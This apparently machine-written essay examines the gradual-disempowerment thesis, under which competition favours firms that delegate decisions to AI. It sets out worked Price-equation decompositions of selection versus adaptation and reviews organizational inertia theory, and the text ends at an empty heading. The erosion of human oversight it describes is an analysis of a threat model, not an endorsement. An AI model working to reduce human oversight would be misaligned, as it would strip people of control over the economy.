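# Market selection among organizations that use AI, and gradual human disempowerment

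## The claim, and the ideas it rests on

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states through many small steps, without AI seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). One mechanism they describe is ordinary market competition, in which companies that hand their decisions to AI may outgrow companies that keep people in charge. Whether competition would do this depends on how organizations change, which sociologists and economists were debating decades before the current AI models.

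Suppose an accounting firm uses AI software to prepare its clients' monthly accounts, and a qualified accountant reads and signs each set before it goes out. This review adds time and expense, so the firm charges $1,000 a month and delivers in a week. A rival opens with the same software, skips the review, and charges $600 for accounts that arrive overnight. It makes slightly more mistakes, but any one client rarely encounters one, so clients reasonably begin to switch. Each might still prefer an industry in which a person reads every set of accounts, because banks and suppliers rely on other companies' accounts when they lend or give credit, but no single client can bring that about by paying the higher fee. A few years later, the first firm has either closed or dropped the review too, and human sign-off has disappeared from the trade even though nobody in it wanted that.

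The two firms are imaginary, but something like the rival exists. In February, Pilot (2026), a bookkeeping company that has served more than 7,000 startups and small businesses, announced a product that it advertises as running the books from onboarding to monthly close "with zero human intervention". Accounting Today's *Pilot touts Meridian, says AI comparable to seasoned accountant* reports that Pilot has since launched Meridian, which hands "review-ready" accounts to an accounting firm's existing team, so people still check Meridian's work.

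*KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that KPMG, one of the world's largest auditors, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to go elsewhere. The fee fell 14 per cent, from $416,000 to $357,000. The cut can't all be attributed to AI, because KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well by then. Grant Thornton replied that good audits still rely on expert human judgment. Average audit fees had risen the year before in every European country but one. The KPMG case shows that at least one client has pushed for a lower price because of AI, but a fee cut is still some way short of ending human sign-off.

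### How organizations change

An organization is a lasting arrangement that pools money and the work of people, and now of software, under common rules to produce something. Companies are the usual example, but hospitals and tax offices count too. In an AI-augmented organization, people work alongside AI systems that do part of the work or make part of the decisions. This definition is broad, and survey results depend on how the question is worded. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites US figures in which 7 per cent of firms use AI to produce goods or services, but 17 per cent use it in some business function.

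An AI-native organization is one whose founders built it around AI, rather than an older one that added it later. Law Gazette's *The way that AI-native law firms handle legal tasks and processes* gives the example of Garfield, a firm that pursues small debt claims and that England's regulator of solicitors began regulating in 2025. Castellacci thinks established companies cannot become AI-native gradually, because they would have to start building their own AI and reach the frontier of the technology at the same time. He therefore explains AI-native firms by their founding. This is a conceptual proposition that he does not test, and it concerns ventures whose core business is developing new AI, a narrower category than one that includes firms like Garfield.

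An industry can change by adaptation or by selection. In adaptation, existing organizations alter themselves by decision, learning or imitation. Selection occurs when some organizations grow, enter, shrink or fail more than others. The number of accounts that a person reads falls just as far whether the accounting firm drops its sign-off, which is adaptation, or closes and its clients go to the rival, which is selection. A single technology can spread in both ways. Garfield competes with other law firms by taking cases directly from claimants, and it also licenses its system to law firms that want to offer it under their own name.

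Most writers on organizations before the late 1970s explained change as adaptation. Hannan and Freeman's *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977) proposed selection as the alternative and founded organizational ecology, the branch of sociology that explains populations of organizations by their rates of founding, failure and change. Its classic tenet, as given in Singh and Lumsden's *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (1990), is that organizations have strong inertia once they exist, so populations change largely through births and deaths. Ecologists later softened this view. Amburgey and Rao's *Organizational Ecology* (1996) quotes the sociologist Glenn Carroll, who wrote in 1988 that adaptive change was severely constrained but not rare, and describes how ecologists then brought adaptation back in and studied how it interacts with selection. It also quotes a warning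 from Carroll that matters a good deal for AI. Efficiency may decide which profit-making firms survive in a competitive industry, but only a "vulgar" reading of the theory makes efficiency the sole criterion everywhere. Political and cultural criteria can also decide which organizations survive.

*Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) sorted the theories of the time by the role they leave to managers. Where selection dominates, that role is "inactive", or symbolic at most, because the environment determines which organizations survive whatever any one manager does. In one family of theories, managers do adapt the organization, but their role is "reactive". They have to read outside pressures correctly and rearrange the organization to suit, with little choice in the matter. Managers shape the organization, and to some extent its surroundings,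 to their own purposes only in what the paper calls the strategic choice view.

Human steering is people's ability to decide what organizations do and to have those decisions take effect and last. The partners of the accounting firm can decide to keep the sign-off, and their staff will carry this out, but the decision won't last if the clients leave. Steering is easy to confuse with adaptation. If the partners drop the sign-off to avoid bankruptcy, the firm has adapted, but the partners have steered very little.

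There is a recent formal counterpart to the two routes. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model an economy in which people and AI agents sort into competing firms. Competence, meaning skill at the tasks, raises output per worker in a firm of any given size. Coordination governs how large a firm can grow before additional workers get in each other's way. In their worked example, output per worker peaks when the number of workers is

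1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1,

where *c* is the average coordination of the staff. They give ordinary human specialists a *c* of 0.75, which makes the best size six. At 0.99 it would be 174, and from 1 upward there is no peak at all: the larger the firm, the more each worker produces. When AI displaces workers inside mixed firms, human employment changes gradually. When AI firms outcompete human ones, it can change suddenly, and better coordination among AI agents is what makes very large AI-heavy firms possible.

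Imas and colleagues describe these as scenarios, not forecasts, and judge that current AI systems are still fairly poor at coordinating. The match with adaptation and selection is also loose, because their model compares one equilibrium with another and does not show whether a given firm changed its staff or was replaced by a firm with different staff.

### The thesis of 2025

Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, culture and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but mainly because none of these systems has ever been able to run without people. Labour has received around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of it. People have money to spend mainly because their work is useful to somebody, and companies produce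 what people with money want. The paper's best example of what happens when a system needs people less is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue. Because it depends less on its citizens' taxes, it can more easily ignore them.

The argument has six claims. Large societal systems currently produce broadly what people want, though nothing guarantees it. Deliberate human action and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought keep them that way. If AI reduces that reliance, people lose both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. The systems also affect one another; a company, for example, can turn profits into political influence and use that influence to make more profit. If the systems drift far enough, and especially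 if they drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the milder version, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse version, they struggle to pay for land, energy and food even though the economy is growing quickly.

Kulveit and colleagues give competition as the reason anyone would let this begin. As AI becomes capable across many cognitive tasks, they write, firms will face intense competitive pressure both to adopt it and to delegate authority to it. That delegation goes well beyond automating routine work. They expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation, and to predict and respond to markets better. Companies that maintain strict human oversight would then "likely find themselves at a significant competitive disadvantage"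 against companies willing to cede substantial control, potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive. They summarize the argument without these hedges: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

They also list other incentives. Firms can copy AI systems for the price of computing power, while human experts take years to train, so investors will favour businesses that run on AI. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow labour law for human staff but face few equivalents for AI. And once people expect a skill to be automated, they stop investing in it, so human workers are a weaker alternative by the time employers choose between them and AI.

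The passage on competition doesn't distinguish between the two routes of change, adaptation and selection. Executives adapt when pressure leads them to delegate, and selection displaces those who refuse. People lose influence either way, so the distinction hardly matters for the thesis as a whole, but it matters a lot for what anyone could do about that loss. A board that gave authority to an AI system can in principle take it back, but a firm that went bankrupt because it refused can no longer serve as an example to others.

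### A narrower argument

The selection half of the claim can stand as an argument of its own, with five premises:

1. Organizations find it hard to change themselves.
2. AI widens the differences between organizations, or speeds up their turnover.
3. So selection does more of the changing, and adaptation less.
4. Selection favours organizations with less human control.
5. No institution can stop this selection or redirect it.

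If all five hold, people lose control of the economy without anyone having decided that they should.

Any one of these ideas can be wrong while the others hold. Organizations may change themselves readily, particularly with AI's help. This argument would then fail, but the broader thesis could still hold, because every accounting firm could drop its sign-off voluntarily and under pressure. AI might also make companies more alike. Castellacci points out that competitors copy a successful use of AI and suppliers soon sell an equivalent, so a firm that stands still gradually becomes like the others again. Even large differences between firms need not determine which ones grow and which fail. If clients rarely change accountants, the better or cheaper firm gains little, and selection stays weak however inert the firms are.

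The argument depends most on the premise about human control, which the opening example takes for granted. In that example, the accountant's sign-off cost money and clients did not value it enough to pay for it. If errors were more costly, or if a bank refused to lend on unsigned accounts, the firm that kept its accountant would have the advantage in the same competition. Strong selection could then leave people with more control than before.

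Astley and Van de Ven describe a view they call collective action, in which organizations negotiate the rules of their own environment instead of merely submitting to it. An agreement among accounting firms to keep the sign-off would be a small example. Kulveit and colleagues propose restraints of this general kind, including limits on AI's autonomy and mandatory human oversight for critical decisions, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

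Kulveit and colleagues assert that there is competitive pressure but do not measure how strong it is. Their paragraph on competition cites two general books on AI and business and does not estimate how much a firm loses by keeping people in charge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) restated the thesis at a machine learning conference that July in *Position*, a position paper, which is a format for arguing a view rather than reporting results. An early reader of *Gradual Disempowerment*, commenting on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, wished its scenarios and empirical claims were more concrete. A later critique, *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the thesis's starting point, how far societal systems serve people today, is also unmeasured.

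*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues that gives some evidence for a weaker claim, that competitive pressure speeds up the adoption of AI. But a firm can adopt a great deal of AI and still have a person approve everything that matters, as the first accounting firm did. Kulveit and colleagues propose economic indicators that come closer to testing the stronger claim: the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI spends without supervision, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. Even these would not settle the matter, because a comparison between industries cannot show whether firms with less human control are outcompeting others in the same industry.

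## Telling selection apart from adaptation in numbers

Testing whether firms with less human control outcompete others requires tracking the size of each firm in an industry and how many of its decisions people make. If the industry's average level of human control falls, some of the fall will have come from firms that changed and some from customers who moved to other firms. An equation from evolutionary biology, worked out by the geneticist George Price around 1970, separates the two amounts exactly. *Population Thinking, Price’s Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* argues for using it in economics, where the amount due to changes within firms is called the "innovation effect" and the amount due to customers moving is called the "selection effect".

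### The Price equation

For an industry, the equation is

mean(*w*) × change in mean(*z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × change in *z*)

- *z* is the trait in question, here the share of a firm's important decisions that people make.
- *w* is a firm's fitness, meaning its size at the end of the period divided by its size at the start. A firm that shrinks by a quarter has a *w* of 0.75. The word implies no merit.
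- mean and E (for "expected value") both stand for an average across firms, in which each firm counts in proportion to its market share at the start. The one exception is the new mean of *z*, which uses the shares at the end.
- Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance, is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if firms with a high *z* grow faster than the rest and negative if they grow more slowly.
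- The change in *z* on the right-hand side is the change inside a single firm.

The covariance measures selection, and E(*w* × change in *z*) measures adaptation. If size means market share and no firm enters, mean(*w*) is always 1, because the shares add up to 100 per cent before and after.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation in a few lines for a population of reproducing organisms, and the same steps work for firms. A firm with a starting share *s* ends with the share *s* × *w* / mean(*w*). The new average is therefore the sum, over all firms, of

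*s* × *w* / mean(*w*) × (*z* + change in *z*).

Multiplying out the bracket splits the sum into a part with the old *z* and a part with the change in *z*. The first part, minus the old average, is Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean(*w*), which is how far the average would have moved if firms had changed only in size. The second part is E(*w* × change in *z*) / mean(*w*). Multiplying everything by mean(*w*) gives the equation. None of these steps depends on how markets work, so the equation holds for any set of firms and no data could refute it.

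Harris calls the second part the mutation term, because in biology it covers the differences between parents and offspring. For a firm that stays in business, it covers whatever the firm has changed about itself. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applied a shorter version of the equation to corporations. That version leaves out the mutation term, so it is exact only if traits carry over unchanged.

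### Two firms, then three

Suppose two accounting firms share a market. Firm A has 60 per cent of the market, and people make 80 per cent of its important decisions. Firm B has the other 40 per cent, and people make 40 per cent of its important decisions. The average share of decisions made by people, weighted by market share, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. A year later, A has 45 per cent of the market and B has 55 per cent. A has also handed some decisions to AI, so people now make 70 per cent of them, while B's figure is still 40 per cent. The new average is 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.535, a fall of 0.105.

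A's fitness is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 and B's is 0.55 / 0.40 = 1.375. The two terms are then:

Selection: (0.6 × 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.375 × 0.4) − 0.64 = −0.060

Adaptation: 0.6 × 0.75 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 1.375 × 0 = −0.045

Selection accounts for 57 per cent of the fall and adaptation for 43 per cent. Selection's contribution can be calculated more quickly by multiplying the share of the market that moved by the difference between the two firms. Fifteen per cent of the market moved from a firm at 0.8 to a firm at 0.4, so selection contributed 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 to the fall.

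Selection changes the average only if firms differ and clients move between them. If people had made 80 per cent of the decisions at B too, any number of clients could have switched without affecting the average. Selection can also raise the average. Had clients moved the other way and left A with 75 per cent of the market, selection would have added 0.06. The two terms can also have opposite signs. If A had grown to 75 per cent while cutting its own *z* to 0.6, selection would have added 0.06 and adaptation would have subtracted 0.15, so people would have lost influence overall even though clients were moving to the firm with more human control.

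Firms also open and close, and the equation has no place for a new one, because its starting size is zero and nothing can be divided by zero. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, therefore writes the change in an industry as selection plus learning plus entry plus exit. Let an AI-native firm, C, enter the same market with a *z* of 0.1 and take 20 per cent of it, which leaves A with 36 per cent and B with 44. A's *z* drops to 0.7 as before. The average is now 0.448, a fall of 0.192, which divides as follows:

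Entry of C: 0.20 × (0.1 − 0.64) = −0.108

Shifts between A and B: (0.36 − 0.60) × (0.8 − 0.64) + (0.44 − 0.40) × (0.4 − 0.64) = −0.048

Change within A: 0.36 × (−0.1) = −0.036

Entry is a form of selection, so selection now accounts for 81 per cent of the fall. Organization A cut its human decisions by the same amount as before, but this contributes less to the fall because A has a smaller share of the market.

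### What economists found when they did this for productivity

Economists have made the same kind of calculation since the early 1990s, with productivity in place of *z*, to find out whether an industry becomes more productive because its firms improve or because better firms displace worse ones. The most common formula comes from *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001), and Holm points out that it slightly generalizes Price's equation. It has five parts. Entry, exit and the shifts between surviving firms are as in the example, but Price's adaptation term is split in two. The within part multiplies the change in each firm's trait by the firm's starting share, which for firm A gives 0.60 × (−0.1) = −0.060. The cross part multiplies the change in a firm's share by the change in its trait, which gives (−0.24) × (−0.1) = +0.024. They add up to the −0.036 above.

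Foster and colleagues applied this decomposition to individual US factories between 1977 and 1987, when multifactor productivity (output relative to labour, capital and materials combined) grew by about 10 per cent in the average industry. The within part accounted for 48 per cent of that growth, the cross part for 34 per cent, entry and exit for 26 per cent, and shifts between surviving plants for minus 8 per cent. If the cross part is counted as adaptation, as in Price's version, adaptation accounts for 82 per cent of the growth. Manufacturing in those years changed mostly by adaptation, though entry and exit still contributed a large share of the growth.

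Services look very different. Foster and colleagues also examined car repair shops from 1987 to 1992, when output per worker rose by 2.4 per cent. Entry and exit contributed 2.7 percentage points, more than the whole increase, while output per worker at the surviving shops fell slightly. New shops were roughly 7 per cent less productive than the shops that stayed open, but the shops that closed were about 14 per cent less productive, so the gain came mostly from the least productive shops closing. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) found that virtually all growth in retail labour productivity in the 1990s came from more productive new establishments displacing much less productive old ones.

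An establishment, however, is a single shop or factory. When a chain closes an old store and opens a better one nearby, the figures show an exit and an entry, although one company made both decisions. Holm warns that selection measured in plant-level studies includes some managerial decision-making. The retail result is strong evidence that an industry can change almost entirely through the turnover of its shops, but weaker evidence that its companies were unable to change.

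### Why the answers differ by method

Foster and colleagues recalculated the manufacturing figures with a formula that weights each plant by the average of its starting and final shares, which divides the cross part between the others. The within part rose from 48 to 65 per cent, shifts between plants went from −8 to +10, and entry and exit hardly changed. Foster and colleagues prefer the first formula because it keeps changes inside plants separate from changes in their size, but the second is less sensitive to errors in the data. For example, if a factory overstates its hours of work in one year, it will look both bigger and less productive than it was, and the first formula counts this error as a real link between size and productivity.

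Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, object to how both formulas treat entrants. The first formula compares a new firm with the industry before that firm arrived. Suppose firm C had entered with 20 per cent of the market and a *z* of 0.54, and A and B had also moved to 0.54. C would then have the same *z* as its competitors, yet the formula would attribute 0.2 × (0.54 − 0.64) = −0.02 to its entry, a fifth of the total fall. Melitz and Polanec compare entrants with the surviving firms at the end of the period, which would make C's contribution zero, and compare exiting firms with the survivors at the start.

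In the original three-firm example, their method puts entry at 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.535) = −0.087 instead of −0.108. The remaining −0.105 is the change in A and B taken together, the same as in the example without C. They split this into the change in the survivors' simple average, which ignores size, and the change in how closely size goes with the trait. All four methods reach the same total:

| Fall in the share of decisions made by people | Within A and B | Between A and B | Cross | Entry of C | Total |
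|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price equation with entry added | 0.036 | 0.048 | none | 0.108 | 0.192 |
| Starting shares, separate cross part | 0.060 | 0.048 | −0.024 | 0.108 | 0.192 |
| Averaged shares | 0.048 | 0.055 | none | 0.089 | 0.192 |
| Survivors as the benchmark | 0.050 | 0.055 | none | 0.087 | 0.192 |

In this example, selection dominates in every row. With real data, the choice of method can matter more. Melitz and Polanec tested the methods on Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, when productivity rose by 40 to 50 per cent. The older formulas misjudged the contribution of entry and exit by up to 10 percentage points of growth, and shifts between surviving firms contributed two to three times as much as those formulas had implied. The error grows the faster firms change, so it would be serious in an industry where old and new firms were all adopting AI at once.

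How size is measured matters even more. Foster and colleagues found that factories whose productivity rose also tended to gain output but use fewer hours of labour, so the cross part is positive if size means output and negative if it means hours worked. In US manufacturing from 1977 to 1982, with size measured in hours, the within part was 122 per cent of the growth in labour productivity, shifts between plants were 85 per cent, the cross part was −127 per cent, and entry and exit were 20 per cent. With averaged shares, the within part for the same plants and years is 59 per cent, shifts between plants are 21 per cent, and entry and exit are 20 per cent. Total growth was only 2.5 per cent, which makes any percentage of it unstable. Holm cites the 85 per cent as one of the few cases in which selection dominates, since most studies find that selection contributes little.

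With AI, the choice between employment and revenue as the measure of firm size could reverse the result. A firm that replaces half of its staff with AI and doubles its sales has grown by revenue, but by employment it has shrunk, and the market would seem to be selecting against it. Sales are the better measure if the question is who controls the economy, though Holm notes that using them makes it hard to say which firms belong to one population, because firms sell in several markets at once and compete with imports.

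The length of the period also affects how much productivity growth a decomposition attributes to entry. Over a year or two, the share will be small almost by construction, because new plants employ few people and have had little time to improve, and the weak ones have had little time to close. In the American studies that Foster and colleagues review, plants that had opened within the past year had 1 per cent of employment, while those that had opened within the past ten years had 26 per cent. The same caution applies when the entrants are AI-native firms that are only a few years old. In downturns, by contrast, Foster and colleagues found that movement between plants, including entry and exit, contributed more to productivity growth.

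Holm extended Price's equation to two levels to measure selection among industries separately from selection among firms in the same industry. In Denmark from 1992 to 2010, the economy was moving from manufacturing to services, where output per worker is lower. Combining this shift with competition between firms made selection look weaker than it was. The average share of decisions made by people could likewise fall across a whole economy because software companies grow faster than nursing homes, even if the firms with more human control were outgrowing their competitors in both industries.

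A single figure therefore supports only limited conclusions. Suppose one study found that selection accounted for 30 per cent of organizational change before AI, and another found that it accounted for 60 per cent afterwards. Together they would show a move from adaptation to selection only if both used the same formula, the same measure of size and periods of the same length, at similar points in the business cycle.

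### An extension to people and AI systems

So far *z* has belonged to the firm as a whole. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, extends Price's equation to the people and AI systems inside organizations. The trait is now performance, which Harré writes as *π*, and the groups can be teams, divisions or whole firms. On the left-hand side is mean(*w*) × change in mean(*π*), and on the right is the sum of five covariances, the last four of them averaged over all groups:

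| Term | Positive when |
|---|---|
| Cov(*w*, *π*) across groups | better-performing groups grow more |
| Cov(*w* of people, *π* of people) | better-performing people gain more influence |
| Cov(*w* of AI, *π* of AI) | the organization uses better-performing AI systems more |
| Cov(*w* of people, *π* of AI) | the people who get ahead work with the better AI systems |
| Cov(*w* of AI, *π* of people) | the most-used AI systems work with the better people |

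The two cross-agent terms in the last two rows are new. If a law firm gave its best AI system to its rising partners, Cov(*w* of people, *π* of AI) would be positive. If it gave that system to its weakest lawyers to bring them up to standard, and the system came into heavy use as a result, Cov(*w* of AI, *π* of people) would be negative.

Harré proposes measuring a person's fitness by promotions, pay or authority over decisions, and an AI system's by how often the organization deploys it or how much computing power it receives. A company with good personnel records and software logs could probably calculate each covariance separately. Adding them up is harder, because promotions and computing hours have no common unit. Harré lists measuring the cross-agent terms with real data as an open question. The paper's case studies, which range from algorithmic trading to Maine's lobster fisheries,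 describe institutions but don't estimate any of the terms.

The algebra has a deeper problem. To calculate a cross-agent term, Harré pairs every person with every AI system, multiplies the person's distance from the average fitness of people by the system's distance from the average performance of AI systems, and weights the result by how much the two work together. With equal weights, these products always add up to zero, because distances from an average cancel out, so a term can be nonzero only if the weights differ. But the change in average performance, on the left-hand side, doesn't depend on the weights, so the two sides can't be equal for every choice of weights. Unlike Price's equation, then, this extension isn't true by arithmetic.

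The extension also has no term for AI systems replacing people. A single team might be half people and half AI systems, with every person performing at 1 and every system at 2. If the systems' share rises to three quarters, average performance rises from 1.5 to 1.75, but all five covariances are zero because there is only one group and no member differs from others of its kind. The extension has no adaptation term either, so it leaves out any change from a person learning or a system being upgraded. The cross-agent terms could help describe how a company matches its people with its AI, but they can't divide a loss of human control into selection and adaptation. Price's original equation, applied firm by firm, does that with less data.

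### What the figures leave open

Even perfect data on every firm would leave open the most important question, which is why firms adapt. In the two-firm example, the equation counts A's cut from 0.8 to 0.7 as adaptation whether its partners thought AI made better decisions, copied B or feared bankruptcy. If A would have stayed at 0.8 without B, competition caused the whole fall of 0.105, including the 0.045 that counts as adaptation. The cut in KPMG's audit fee would also count as adaptation, since no client had to change auditors to get it. A large adaptation term is therefore poor evidence that humans are steering the change.

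The same difficulty affects Melitz and Polanec's benchmark. They define the contribution of surviving firms as the change that would have occurred without entry and exit. This assumes that the survivors would have behaved the same way if no firm had entered, which is doubtful if A changed because C entered.

The selection term has the opposite weakness, since it may include changes that competition over human control did not cause. B may have grown because its office was in a better location or because a rich owner subsidized its prices. Clients would then have moved for reasons unrelated to who makes B's decisions, and the average would still have fallen by the same 0.060. Harré notes that Price's equation in general rests on covariances alone, with no assumptions about causes. Growth is also partly a choice. Holm cites research in which managers of highly productive firms pursue aims other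 than expansion, so a firm may fail to gain market share simply because its owners don't want it to grow.

Separating these explanations requires evidence from outside the equation. For example, a rule might suddenly make it easier to change accountants in one region but not in a similar one next to it. If firms in the first region then cut human review faster than firms in the second, competition would be the likely reason, even if hardly any clients had moved.

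## Structural inertia: why organizations are slow to change

The narrower argument for gradual disempowerment assumes that organizations have difficulty changing themselves. Organizational ecologists try to explain why with structural inertia theory, which they have tested on airlines, newspapers, charities and savings associations.

### From a starting assumption to a product of selection

In 1977 Hannan and Freeman argued that if strong inertial pressures hold an organization's structure in place, models of competition and selection will explain a population of organizations better than models in which each organization adapts. Their examples of these pressures include past investment in assets, decision-makers' limited information, and the balance of power inside the organization. An accounting firm that has just leased a floor of offices for its reviewers has a reason to keep using them,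 and the head of the review department will argue for keeping them.

Their 1984 revision made inertia a result of selection. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) sets out the steps of the argument, then tests them on American airlines. Formal organizations have two advantages over other groups that act together, reliability and accountability. Reliability means delivering what was promised, on time and at the promised quality, and customers may value it above efficiency. Eastern Airlines guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle service, and in June 1961 it provided an extra aircraft for one passenger because the scheduled flight was full. The airline lost money on the extra flight but gained more from the publicity.

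Accountability means that an organization can document how it used its resources and which rules and decisions led to an outcome. People demand this most when a product carries serious risk. For example, a hospital's ability to show that its doctors followed accepted procedures may matter more than whether a given patient recovers completely.

An organization can be reliable and accountable only if its structure stays much the same from day to day, so it formalizes its goals and standardizes its routines. Its staff then have an interest in the existing arrangements and defend them. The features that make the organization dependable therefore also make it hard to change. Investors, clients and members favour dependable organizations, so these survive more often. Over time the population contains more and more organizations that resist change, even if nobody wants them to.

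The argument depends on the environment rewarding reliability and accountability. The clients in the opening example chose a lower price instead, leaving for a cheaper firm that made slightly more mistakes, and in a market like theirs selection would produce less inertia. But if Hannan and Freeman were right about what modern societies reward, their theory gives some reason to doubt that competition favours firms with less human control. An accountant's signature is a form of accountability, though how well it protects the accountant from being replaced depends on whether clients, courts and regulators would accept a software log instead.

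Inertia in this theory is relative. A structure has high inertia when the organization reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes. A firm that needs three years to reorganize is flexible enough in a market that changes every twenty years. If the market changes every year, the same firm will finish each reorganization with a design that suited conditions two or three years earlier. A firm can therefore become inert without changing itself, because the technology around it has begun to change faster.

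### Core and peripheral features

Hannan and Freeman thought an organization's core features were harder to change than its peripheral ones. The four core features are its stated goals, its forms of authority, its core technology (including the skills of its staff) and its marketing strategy, meaning broadly which clients it serves and how it attracts resources. Other features are peripheral. Some peripheral arrangements, such as a joint venture or a merger with a similar firm, protect the core from uncertainty or widen the organization's links with its surroundings. For the accounting firm, a merger with the practice across the street would be peripheral. Ending human sign-off would affect a core feature, the firm's form of authority, because it would change who has the final say over a set of accounts.

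The 1984 theory predicts that core changes are rarer than peripheral ones, and become rarer still as an organization grows older and larger. It also predicts that core changes are dangerous, because they can undo at once much of what an established organization relies on: working routines, staff who know their roles, and clients who know what to expect. This may return the organization to the higher risk of failure that new organizations face, which ecologists call the liability of newness. Peripheral changes should carry little or no such risk.

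Two decades later, Hannan himself, writing with Pólos and Carroll in *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), called the list of core features ad hoc. Citing a 1995 review by Barnett and Carroll among others, they pointed out that researchers had counted a very wide variety of features as core. For example, Kelly and Amburgey list the change of structure studied in research on Toronto voluntary organizations as a core change, while Singh and Lumsden give it as an example of a peripheral one. A researcher whose results do not fit the theory can therefore always move a feature from one list to the other.

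### How one change sets off others

The 2003 theory replaces the list with a measure of how much else a change disturbs. An organization consists of units, and some units' decisions constrain others. When one unit changes its rules, the practices of the units below it may no longer conform. Those units adjust, and their adjustments may put other units in violation. Hannan and colleagues call the whole sequence a cascade, and they define a change as significant if it starts one.

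When General Motors adopted its decentralized structure in 1920, its plan did not settle which decisions would belong to the divisions and which to headquarters. Alfred Sloan, who later ran the company, described how changes in product policy, coordination and finance had to follow. A change may also violate rules that have gone unused for so long that people have forgotten them. For example, an accounting firm that stops having a qualified accountant sign off on accounts might discover that its insurance covers only accounts with that signature.

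The length of a cascade depends on how the units are connected. Let *p* be the probability that a change in one unit forces a change in a unit directly below it. The number of further changes to expect is then

*p* × (paths of one step) + *p*² × (paths of two steps) + *p*³ × (paths of three steps) + …

where the paths run downward from the unit that made the first change. Hannan and colleagues call this number the unit's centrality. Its average over all units is the organization's intricacy, *I*. The average time that a unit takes to adjust is the organization's viscosity, *v*, by analogy with honey, which is slower to stir than water. If any unit is equally likely to start a cascade, the expected time that units spend reorganizing is *v* × *I*, counting the time of each unit separately even where they work in parallel.

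An organization with three units, a *p* of 0.5 and a *v* of four months gives these results:

| Arrangement of the three units | Further changes if the top unit starts | Intricacy | Expected months of reorganizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top unit directs both others | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| The first directs the second, which directs the third | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| The first directs both others, and the second also directs the third | 1.25 | 0.58 | 2.3 |

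The third arrangement is the worst because one unit answers to two others and may have to adjust twice. The comparison between the first two is less obvious. The paper describes the top unit of a flat hierarchy as less central than the top unit of a chain, but by the paper's formula it is more central whenever *p* is below 1. A chain has higher intricacy only because its middle unit can also start a cascade.

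To link reorganization to failure, Hannan and colleagues assume that a unit misses more opportunities while it is reorganizing. Suppose that two opportunities a month reach each unit and that reorganizing raises the chance of missing each one by 0.25. The organization then misses about 1.15 extra opportunities per cascade (2.3 × 2 × 0.25) under the third arrangement, and about 0.7 under the first. Missed opportunities slow the growth of resources, and organizations with fewer resources fail more often, so the increase in the risk of failure grows with *v* × *I*. Hannan and Freeman had assumed in 1984 that the risk rises during reorganization, and here that follows as a theorem.

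The theorem depends on several assumptions that keep the mathematics simple, such as a single *p* for every pair of units. The comparison also stops when the longer of two cascades ends, so it leaves out any later gains from the new structure. General Motors survived its reorganization and came to dominate its industry. Sloan credited this partly to mistakes by competitors, including Ford, and Hannan and colleagues think it plausible that the main carmakers were all suffering from reorganization at the time. If so, how much reorganizing harms a firm depends partly on whether its competitors are reorganizing too, and a firm that changes along with its whole industry may be at little disadvantage.

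### When selection favours inertia

In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) extended the theory from single organizations to populations. Their main theorem is that median inertia rises over time in a population that no new organizations enter. Organizations that reorganize readily face the risks of reorganization more often, so fewer of them survive, and the survivors are more inert on average. In terms of Price's equation, average inertia could rise through selection alone, without any organization becoming more rigid.

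Selection favours inertia more strongly when an organization is intricate, or when it is opaque, meaning that people cannot see how its units depend on one another. Both conditions limit foresight. Managers who could foresee a whole cascade would start only the changes that did more good than harm, so the ability to change would be an advantage. Managers who see only the first step will underestimate the harm and start changes that damage the organization, so a firm whose staff block most proposals may outlive one whose staff carry them out. Selection favours inertia less strongly in organizations with high cultural asperity, the paper's term for, roughly, how strictly an organization's culture limits the structures it will accept.

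The theorem applies only to closed populations, which is a significant limit because few industries stay closed for long. New organizations can bring median inertia back down if they are more flexible than the old ones. But the theorem does suggest that if an industry had little entry for decades, perhaps because a regulator kept newcomers out, most of its firms would be inert when technology suddenly changed.

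### The airlines

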